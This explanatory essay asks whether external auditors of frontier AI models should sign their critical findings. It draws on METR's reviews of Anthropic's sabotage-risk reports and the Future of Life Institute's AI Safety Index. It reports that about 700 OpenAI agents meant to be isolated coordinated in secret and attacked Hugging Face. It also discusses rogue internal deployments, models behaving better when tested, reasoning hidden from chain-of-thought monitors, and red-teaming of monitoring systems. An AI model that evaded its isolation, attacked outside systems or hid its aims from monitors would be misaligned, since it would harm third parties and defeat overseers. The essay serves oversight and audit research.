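# Should external auditors of frontier AI models sign their critical findings?

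## What is an external AI audit, and what does it mean to sign a finding?

In an external audit of an AI model, people whom the developer does not employ examine the model, its safeguards or the developer's safety claims. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies bring in external auditors to test their most capable models, and the auditors sometimes conclude that a model is dangerous or that a safeguard does not work. That conclusion can be published under a person's name, an organisation's name or no name. The field has no settled rule on which to use.

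A model is the trained program that produces the answers in a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls a general-purpose model "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available on a broad set of capability tests. The paper uses capability instead of the usual proxies, computing power and money spent, because capability bears more directly on risk. Under this definition, a model that hasn't changed can stop being frontier because others overtake it.

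Brundage and colleagues use the word "audit" only for a systematic, evidence-based examination with deep access to information that the developer keeps private. They wrote that frontier AI auditing, by that standard, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. A broader definition that includes short rounds of testing, document reviews and deliberate attacks on safeguards is better suited to the question of whether auditors should sign their findings, because a reviewer who runs tests for five days and one who inspects a whole company both reach a conclusion that somebody could sign.

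### Who does the work, and what they hand over

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, estimates that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some of the best known are non-profits. METR measures how long a task a model can finish unaided, SecureBio tests for biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and Apollo Research looks for signs that a model deceives its users. Commercial firms also compete for the work, including the consultancy Accenture, which has a partnership with Anthropic. Government testers include the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Individuals test models too, including academics, specialists whom a developer recruits for a few days of probing,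 and red-teamers, who attack safeguards to see whether they fail.

Almost all external auditing happens by agreement. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that safety testing depends on developers working voluntarily with outsiders. The developer therefore has a large say in how long the outsiders get and what they may see. For its assessment of OpenAI's Astra model, SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days and cut the scope to fit, but got only four. According to AEF-1, the voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed this, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

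An external audit most often produces a set of test results. Reviewers give the model questions, tasks or staged scenarios and analyse what it does. Some tests measure the model's capabilities, some look for unprompted bad behaviour, and some try to get past its protections. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning text and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR then ran the model on its own suite of software tasks. The published post opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post.

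Other reviewers run few or no tests and instead examine the developer's own reasoning. A developer may write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes several ways to check one. Reviewers can re-run the key tests to see whether they get the same results. They can also ask whether a test measures what it should. A quiz about pathogens, for example, might measure the ability to make a biological weapon or just knowledge of ordinary microbiology. Or they can follow the whole argument from evidence to conclusion, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

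OpenAI chose this kind of review in 2025 for gpt-oss, a model that anyone may download and alter. The company had trained versions of it for harmful purposes to estimate the worst a malicious user could do. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to critique the method over several weeks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) adds that the company recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it declined the rest. METR did a similar review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first real audits, at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

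An incident investigation reconstructs what an AI system did after something has gone wrong, whereas testing examines what a system might do. In July 2026, autonomous systems from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and two outside evaluators investigated the attack, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

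Since autumn 2026, some reviewers have also worked as embedded evaluators, who spend a period inside a developer with access to its systems or staff. Accenture staff do this at Anthropic, and four organisations have begun a more limited version at OpenAI. "Embedded" describes where the reviewer works, and an embedded evaluator could produce any of the products above.

### When a finding is critical

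A critical finding is a conclusion that a model is dangerous, that a safeguard fails, or that the evidence does not support a developer's safety claim. A favourable finding is the opposite; Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who agrees with the company that the risk from its models is currently low. Many results are neither. The length of software task that a model can complete, for example, is a measurement, and it becomes critical only when compared with a claim or a threshold. Suppose a developer reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous level of skill, and a reviewer repeats the test and gets a score just above that level. The second score contradicts the developer's claim, even though the two scores may be almost identical. A report should therefore specify which claim the test was meant to address, as OpenAI recommends in its guidance on evaluations.

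An invented case will make this easier to follow. Every name and number in it is made up.

A developer states in its safety case that its safeguard refuses at least 95% of requests for help in growing dangerous pathogens. Northfield, an outside non-profit, writes 40 such requests as a determined user might word them. It counts a failure whenever the model gives usable help. Its report contains the sentence "The safeguard fails on 12 of 40 requests."

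That is a failure rate of 30%. If the developer's claim were true, we would expect about two failures in 40, and the chance of seeing twelve or more would be below one in a million (assuming that the 40 are a fair sample of the requests the claim covers, and that one failure does not make another likelier). So the finding counts heavily against the claim. If Northfield had found no failures, the result would have favoured the claim but not established the 95%, because a safeguard that fails 7% of the time would still show no failures in 40 requests about once in twenty tests. A modest test can therefore provide strong evidence against a safety claim even when it is too small to confirm that claim. UK AISI describes a similar limit for the whole field, saying that the science is too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

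The arithmetic is simple, but calling the 40 requests "a fair sample" takes judgement, because somebody at Northfield had to decide what to ask, how hard to push, and how much help counts as usable. The developer could reply that no real user writes like that, or that the grader marked vague textbook answers as failures. A sceptical reader would ordinarily ask to see the requests, but Northfield has good reason to withhold them, since a list of prompts that extract pathogen advice is itself hazardous. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in a piece that UK AISI summarises, calls this "selective disclosure", in which evaluators state their purpose and method but withhold dangerous datasets and the details of successful attacks. A reader who cannot repeat the test has to rely on the people who ran it, and may want to know who they are.

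### What "disclosing the reviewer" can mean

People who call for reviewers to disclose who they are may mean different things. They may differ, for one, on whose name should appear: the organisation's, everyone's on the team, that of the lead who answers for the whole audit, or that of the person who wrote a particular finding. These may be the same in a small audit but differ in a large one, because few organisations have all the expertise they need and several may share the work. In such cases, Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, including its scope, conclusions and report, though they note that the lead might be a mere front for a subcontractor who does the real work. Northfield's director could sign the pathogen report in good faith without having read request number 17.

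A reviewer's name can also be disclosed to some people and not others. For the text of an audit, Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's board and senior executives see everything, that regulators do so in some cases, and that the public gets a summary which the auditor attests is fair. Names could be disclosed to the same groups or to different ones. In practice the developer will often know who the reviewers are, so leaving their names off the published report hides little from the company it criticises. Apollo Research's embedded assessors at OpenAI, for instance, talk to a list of pre-approved employees and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone who is not on it. Anonymity can hide more when a red-teamer has attacked a public product from home without signing any agreement, because the developer may not know who they are.

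Reviewers may want to be named for the credit, which helps them get their next job or grant. Their organisations want credit too. Brundage and colleagues complain that developers sometimes use evaluators without naming them, so other companies cannot seek them out. A name can also make somebody answerable for a finding that turns out to be wrong.

A signature can also serve as a check on conflicts of interest, of which this field has many. METR has disclosed that it works out of a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects "have close personal relationships with AI company staff". Accenture evaluates Anthropic and also has a business relationship with the company to promote the use of Anthropic's tools. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective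 altruism, a movement that directs money and careers towards the causes it judges most important. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that some of this is unavoidable because people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths before.

These purposes may require different people to be named. Reviewers can decline to be named for credit. For responsibility, at least one person or organisation must be able to answer for the work, though it might be enough for a regulator to know who that is. A check for conflicts of interest must cover everyone who could have biased the result, including anyone who would rather not be named. Brundage and colleagues therefore want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they audit, and everyone else involved to disclose any they hold.

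### One finding, four attributions

The Northfield example has a few more invented facts, which a reader of the report does not know at first. Ellen Marsh, a microbiologist, wrote the 40 requests and graded the answers alone. Eighteen months earlier, she left one of the developer's competitors, and she still owns shares in that company.

Under personal attribution, the sentence appears with her name. A reader can look up her publications and see that she is qualified to judge what counts as usable help. Her professional profile probably lists her old job, which might raise doubts. It doesn't list her shares, so a reader who has reason to ask about them won't find an answer unless she or Northfield discloses them. Her name alone also doesn't show that she graded alone, so the report would have to state who did what.

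With institutional attribution, the report reads "Northfield found". The reader can study Northfield's earlier reports, its funders and, if it follows AEF-1, a statement of its conflicts of interest and the conditions under which it worked. That statement may mention that a team member used to work for a competitor. But the reader doesn't learn whether the grader was a microbiologist or a software engineer, or whether the same person was responsible for last year's much-criticised report. If the finding proves wrong, Northfield is held responsible, and any consequences for Marsh are handled internally.

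Suppose instead that Marsh publishes the finding as "Halyard", an alias under which she has published nine findings in three years, seven of which the developers later confirmed. This is pseudonymous attribution. The reader learns nothing about her degree, former employer or shares, and cannot rule out that Halyard works for a competitor today. But the reader can check Halyard's track record, which is arguably more relevant than any degree to whether the 12 of 40 result will hold up. An alias used for only one report would have no such record and would amount to plain anonymity.

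With a sealed identity, a registry, regulator or other trusted body knows that the reviewer was Marsh, but readers don't. The report might carry the line "reviewer's identity held by the registry". Readers learn only what the body is prepared to confirm, perhaps that the reviewer has a doctorate in microbiology and has declared her financial interests. If the body asks about shares, it may discover a holding that a member of the public who knew her full name would have missed. If it doesn't ask, or doesn't disclose what it learns, readers are worse off than if they had the name, and they can't tell. The value of a sealed identity therefore depends on how the body works and whether readers have grounds to trust it.

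Northfield can sign the finding differently for different audiences. It could print its own name on the cover, give Marsh's name to a regulator, and let her claim the work publicly a year later if she wants to.

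## Whose names appear on audits of frontier AI models today?

Northfield is invented, but published work shows how some real evaluators sign. METR publishes its assessments under its own name, and its three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports identify the people who did the work only as "a small team within METR". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, names the people who grade AI companies on safety for it but keeps each person's grades confidential. In both cases, readers can't tell who reached a particular critical finding.

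### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on the "sabotage risk" from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) lists its four authors and the two people who reviewed it internally, Daniel M. Ziegler and Evan Hubinger.

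METR's external *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), released on the same day, has the organisation's full name and postal address in its letterhead, but names no reviewer in its opening pages or its long appendix on process. METR's team had read the unredacted report and other internal material, as Anthropic's own reviewers presumably had, so confidentiality alone can't explain why only Anthropic's reviewers are named. METR gives no reason in the appendix. Anthropic knew who METR's reviewers were, because they discussed the material with its staff in a shared Slack channel.

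METR agreed that the risk was low and spent most of the review on the quality of the argument. It asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions that METR's assessment would rely on, then sought interviews with employees who had not seen the company's answers. By publication it had completed one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. Anthropic relied partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model produces before it answers. METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory pursue bad aims "instinctually", leaving no sign of them in that text, though it considered this unlikely.

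METR sorted its disagreements into three grades. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue adds real uncertainty about some claim but does not change the key conclusion. A critical issue would probably affect the key conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor, 3 significant and no critical issues.

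Anthropic had meanwhile revised its report to address many of METR's points. Some of the 12 issues in the published review were new, so more than half of the original 23 must have dropped out. The final review is therefore a poor guide to how critical the reviewers had been, because an objection could disappear once Anthropic had acted on it.

One of these exchanges survives in the appendix. Training that penalises certain kinds of written reasoning may teach a model to leave out the revealing parts. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Whoever at METR pressed the question did the public a service, but their name isn't public.

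In its next review, METR found a way to keep its earlier objections visible. The *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February, and Anthropic revised its report within a week. METR published two reviews, one of each version of the report. The second omits two significant and six minor issues raised in the first, and an appendix lists all eight.

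METR again accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, though less comfortably than in October. It wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding bad goals from the company's tests, and METR marked its agreement with this claim as "uncertain". It had doubts partly because a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, and partly because Anthropic relied on a small survey of its own employees to show what the model could not do.

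METR's third review centred on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff members. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on the survey. The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

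METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several faults in this evidence:

- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box, so even a unanimous result would have been compatible with a large risk.
- Five of the 16 had first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant but left alone the people whose answers implied less risk.
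- One of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.
- The survey's title and wording suggested that its purpose was to rule the danger out.

METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR agreed because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated any risky field of science. Without such outside evidence, METR wrote, it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic, and it would have classed some of the issues as critical unless the company supplied enough further evidence.

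This review contains the clearest critical finding of the three, since METR rejected the developer's case for a safety claim. It also visibly depends on judgement. Someone had to decide how much weight to give a few uneventful months, and a different reviewer could have given them less and reached a harsher conclusion from the same facts. The document attributes that decision to "we".

METR again published two versions because Anthropic had promised changes, including a correction of the miscounted answer. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first version, which assesses the report as Anthropic originally supplied it.

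### What the developers could cut or block

Anthropic had a say in the text of all three reviews. Its mutual non-disclosure agreement with METR gave it the right to review the text before publication. Anthropic did so in October 2025 and changed nothing. METR described an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for confidential information but would not judge METR's conclusions.

By March 2026, the formal terms were stricter, and Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. METR said this was because it was still piloting the review process. During the publication review, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had scaled up and trained the new model. METR said none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. The veto still applied in May, when Anthropic asked for no redactions.

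Anthropic let both reviews appear, including the one that found its evidence inadequate. It had also allowed METR to say publicly at any point that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if it had blocked one. Still, because Anthropic could veto publication, a name on the May review would identify who wrote it but couldn't show whether the same person had written a harsher review that was never published. OpenAI had similar control over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it approved in June 2026. METR wants future agreements to cover redactions only.

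Most of METR's work involves this kind of cooperation. METR lists 22 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026, including its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Of these, 19 are labeled "Partnership". The other three, all on DeepSeek or Qwen models, had "No company involvement".

METR obtained better terms for a broader exercise in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. None of the four companies had the right to approve the report. The report's executive summary names no individual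 reviewer.

The companies kept other kinds of influence. Any of them could have left the pilot before approving the use of its non-public information, without readers learning that it had taken part. Each could also have METR redact or anonymise information about itself, so the public might not know which company a fact concerned, let alone which reviewer had found it. METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

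METR also disclosed that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. It connected such choices to its need for good working relationships with the companies. Dropping a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing, but when the auditor depends on the company that benefits, a reader would like to know how close the decision was. An institutional signature doesn't show whether anyone on the team objected.

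Disagreement within the team did come up in METR's next large study of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's own citation for the study lists "METR" as the author.

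The study's central estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some internal disagreement and uncertainty among METR's team. Because the range is so wide, it would matter whether the most experienced reviewer leaned towards 1.3 or 3. Readers can't tell this from a collective estimate, and the redactions make it hard for them to form their own estimate.

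Six METR researchers have since received employee-level access to Anthropic's systems, under terms that waive the company's right to block their publications, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

### People who speak under their own names

Individuals do speak publicly about these assessments. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, answered the November study in a long signed post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, defended the redactions, and accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check. Because he signed the post, readers who dispute his defence can address their objections to him.

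*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, quotes a statement that Ajeya Cotra of METR made under her own name. She credited the investigation to "some of my colleagues", without naming them. She said that, on her reading of their report and of Anthropic's safety policy, the company seemed already to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra put her name to a critical conclusion, but she did so as a reader of the report, not as one of the people who had examined the evidence.

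A case from March 2026 comes closer to a finding by one person. According to the summary on METR's website, "a METR staff member" spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. The summary attributes the work to a single person, which the reviews don't do for any of their findings, but it doesn't name that person.

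### Named graders with confidential grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), by contrast, names its reviewers and gives a short biography of each. In the summer edition, a panel of seven experts graded nine AI companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The panel included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, and David Krueger, a founding research director at what is now UK AISI. It worked mainly from public documents and a survey of the companies, so it saw far less than METR's reviewers did.

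Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Index also quotes panellists who called the companies' efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate" and described one strategy as "complete passivity", but it doesn't attribute either remark to a particular panellist. The Institute averaged the experts' grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Each expert graded only the areas that matched their expertise, so a reader who knows all seven names still doesn't know which of them graded a given company on a given subject.

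The published grades hide some disagreement among the panellists. Mistral received an F in five areas and a D- in the sixth. On the Institute's scale, an F is worth 0, a D- 0.7 and a D 1. If every panellist had given Mistral an F in those five areas, its overall average could not have exceeded 1 divided by 6, or about 0.17, but the Index gives it 0.33. At least one panellist must have given Mistral more than an F in an area where the published grade is F, and readers can't find out who or why.

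Publishing the panellists' names is useful even without their individual grades. The Institute states that it chose people without conflicts of interest, and readers can check this against the biographies. Sneha Revanur, for example, leads Encode, which advocates regulation of AI. A company that suspects advocates of grading harshly can see that she is on the panel, though it can't see how she graded. Publishing the names also puts the panellists' reputations behind the overall result, but none of them has to defend a particular F.

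For this edition, the Institute also revised its company survey to ask about each external evaluator's financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence on the developer. Because these questions cover ties to the developer, they could miss an interest like Ellen Marsh's shares in a competitor.

### What the record supports

The table sets out who is named in each work and what influence the developer had. Anthropic's own report is there for comparison.

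| Work | Who is named | Can a reader link a finding to one person? | Developer's influence on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, Anthropic's own risk report, October 2025 | Four authors and two internal reviewers | No, only to the group | Anthropic's own document |
| METR, review of that report, October 2025 | METR | No | Publication review; no changes |
| METR, review for Opus 4.6, March 2026 | METR | No | Publication review and veto; one issue reworded |
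| METR, summary of attacks on Anthropic's monitoring, March 2026 | METR; "a METR staff member" | To one person, without a name | Not stated in the summary |
| METR, review of automated R&D risks, May 2026 | METR | No | Publication review and veto; no redactions |
| METR, *Frontier Risk Report*, executive summary, May 2026 | METR | No | No right of approval; redactions and silent exit allowed |
| METR, study of AI-driven acceleration, November 2026 | METR, as author in the citation | Not from the citation | Redaction of non-public information |
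| Future of Life Institute, Safety Index, July 2026 | Seven panellists, with biographies | No, individual grades are confidential | Survey answers from five of the nine companies |

This is good evidence of METR's practice but weak evidence of the field's. Five of the six METR works in the table concern Anthropic alone, so they reflect the habits of one evaluator and the terms it reached mostly with one developer. They count for much less than six independent examples would. Apollo Research, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation may each follow a different practice. Government institutes sometimes sign collectively. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) credits essays on testing methods to the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes, without naming a writer. But essays on method don't criticize a company, and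 an institute might have a different rule for a report that does.

A developer can thank outside testers by name in a system card, the document it publishes about a new model. These acknowledgements would raise a count of named reviewers, but they only show who took part unless the card also records who tested what. The developer chooses whom to thank and which results to print, so the acknowledgements could name a tester who rejects the document's conclusions.

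## What speaks for signing a critical finding, and why are reviewers reluctant?

A name on a critical finding helps readers judge who made it and gives the reviewer a reason to be careful. It also lets developers and future employers hold the finding against the reviewer. METR usually publishes under its own name alone, but in August 2026 two of its staff and a contractor signed a report on the attack OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face. They also disclosed what had worried them while writing it, so the report is useful evidence on both the case for signing and the reluctance to sign.

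### What a name lets readers do

Outsiders have already used names to look for conflicts of interest among evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced the people and money behind the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, and noticed that some names recurred across their websites. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Page Hedley, who co-founded and runs Guidelight, had earlier advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and run the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which Bak-Coleman counts among the effective altruism charities.

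Bak-Coleman combined many such links into a graph. In his summary, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all of them. He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement in the oil industry. Then he applies METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less.

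Bak-Coleman's critique shows connections, but he gives no case in which one changed a finding. He writes that his point is the structure and how the public sees it, not anyone's conduct. He also used AI extensively to build the graph and asks readers to report errors, so any single link needs checking. He found the names on staff and board pages, not on signed findings, so an organisation that lists its people already gives outsiders much of what they need. But a staff page doesn't show who worked on which audit. METR's test covers that too, since METR must write down how the staff with conflicts contributed.

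An affiliation is a poor substitute for a name because it can leave out a person's other connections. In September, Dattani signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how developers should treat outside evaluators. The letter lists him as a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and doesn't mention his seat on METR's board. The omission isn't improper, because the letter gives affiliations only to identify people. But a reader who saw only "co-founder of an insurance start-up" would have missed the connection to METR, which they could have found in a minute with his name.

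A signature lets readers look up the reviewer's background, but what they find may be ambiguous, and they still have to decide which facts matter. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, spent three years at OpenAI before leaving in 2022. That might suggest sympathy for the company, but TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that she described herself as one of its most openly critical employees, which might suggest the reverse.

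A signature also gives reviewers a personal reason to be careful. Suppose that Ellen Marsh, the invented microbiologist, marked harmless textbook answers as safeguard failures. If the report carries only Northfield's name, she can take her next job with a clean record, but if she signed the finding, future employers can trace the mistake to her. Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, made a related point when he helped to found a professional association for algorithmic auditors. He said in Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) that debates about standards overlook the people who do the work, and that "those people need to be professionals". The association planned a code of conduct and, eventually, a certification programme, but neither can have much effect unless somebody knows who carried out a given audit.

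Signing also lets reviewers get credit for good work. After the Hugging Face report came out in August, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who co-wrote it, wrote a personal post for Planned Obsolescence that called the attack a major warning shot. She said the opinions were hers, not those of her employer or fellow investigators. She could write as someone who had seen the evidence, whereas in November she would comment on METR's study of Anthropic only as a reader. Because the Hugging Face report had named her, readers could give her opinion of the attack more weight.

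Finally, a developer can dismiss an anonymous report by suggesting that a competitor or an amateur wrote it. It can't do that if a microbiologist with twenty published papers signed the report, though having her name makes it easier to attack her.

### Can readers judge the evidence alone?

One objection to signing is that a finding is true or false whoever made it. If Northfield published its 40 requests, its grading rules and the model's answers, another laboratory could repeat the test in an afternoon, and Marsh's shares in a competitor wouldn't matter. Names might even do harm, because readers could accept a weak result from a famous researcher and ignore a sound one from an unknown researcher.

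That reply works for tests that others can repeat, but not when the developer gave the reviewer private access, because outsiders then can't examine the same evidence and have to trust the reviewer's judgement. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains why outsiders so often can't examine the evidence. The developer wants to keep its model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) private, and the evaluator may want to hide its questions so that the developer can't prepare the model for them.

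AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage directs, tried to satisfy both sides in an audit of Google's Gemini. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the audit combined encrypted questions and encrypted model weights inside protected hardware, so neither party saw the other's secrets. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. It gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The method solved the privacy problem between AVERI and Google, but the public can check only the two parties' reputations.

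Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI, a government body, could not test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI had said that its external red-teaming confirmed that the safeguards blocked every verified serious attack. Without an independent test, a reader would reasonably want to know who the red-teamers were and how good they are.

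### Three names on the Hugging Face report

Outsiders could check even less of the Hugging Face investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, managed to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, and worked for METR as a contractor.

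They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. Their first report to the company raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. Their second report noted that the data were incomplete, so OpenAI supplied a fuller set and had them back on 15 and 16 August, which brought the total to six days.

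The extra days changed the evidence substantially. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. The sets overlapped, and the investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in all. They estimate that the agents in this collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

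On the third visit, Wijk and colleagues also corrected a mistake. The word "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the agents' messages, and they had first taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. It turned out to be the name of an agent, one of the main organisers. If they had published after two days, three people might have signed a report containing that mistake.

Readers can't repeat this work. OpenAI limited the report to thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private report to the company had contained more than a hundred. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, and it says even its own researchers can't use it. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they used about $400,000 in free computing credits to have agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most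 of the analysis, although that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warned that these agents were often unreliable and said they couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

So the quality of the report depends heavily on what three people decided to check by hand and when they distrusted their assistants. Their names help a reader judge whether they were likely to do this well, but because they are named as a team, the reader can't tell who was responsible for a particular conclusion. Nor do the names make up for the limits OpenAI set on the investigation. The agreed questions covered 26 June to 13 July and left out whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave an even shorter period, 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts do date from 7 July or later. A reader impressed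 by the signatures could easily assume that the team had investigated more than it had.

### Fear of losing access

In a footnote to the report, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they had been aware their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. They said this concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their substantive claims.

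This is evidence from three named people that dependence on access influenced how they wrote up an investigation. It doesn't show that they suppressed a finding, and they don't identify the passages affected. Similarly, METR had earlier admitted that it sometimes left out an unflattering but marginal claim, partly to preserve its working relationships.

The other testimony is weaker. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who backed the state's new laws on AI auditors, relayed what unnamed evaluators had told her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University,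 asked in an interview with CNBC (2026) whether an auditor would stop getting work after an unfavourable report. None of them named a developer that had shut an evaluator out for this reason.

Some evidence suggests that developers tolerate criticism. OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues back twice after they had complained about the data. Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access months after METR had judged part of Anthropic's risk report inadequate. But these examples come only from relationships that survived. An evaluator who lost access over a harsh draft might have nothing to publish, and few people would hear about it.

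Leaving individual names off a report might not relieve this pressure. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though it uses access and computing credits that developers provide. It also had about $71 million in new funding commitments by August, according to CNBC, so it stands to lose data more than income. A developer could punish a report by excluding METR as a whole, whether or not Wijk had signed. According to the footnote, the investigators were afraid that developers would stop inviting anyone, and an anonymous team would have had the same reason to soften its report.

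### Future jobs in a small field

Individuals have more to lose in their careers. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and many of the people who understand frontier models work for the few developers able to build them. A reviewer who signs a harsh report on a company may be ruling out a future job there. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that an assessor might later take a job at a company they have assessed, and compare this to regulators who join the firms they used to oversee. They also note that an assessor who used to work for a developer may hold shares that can't be sold for some time.

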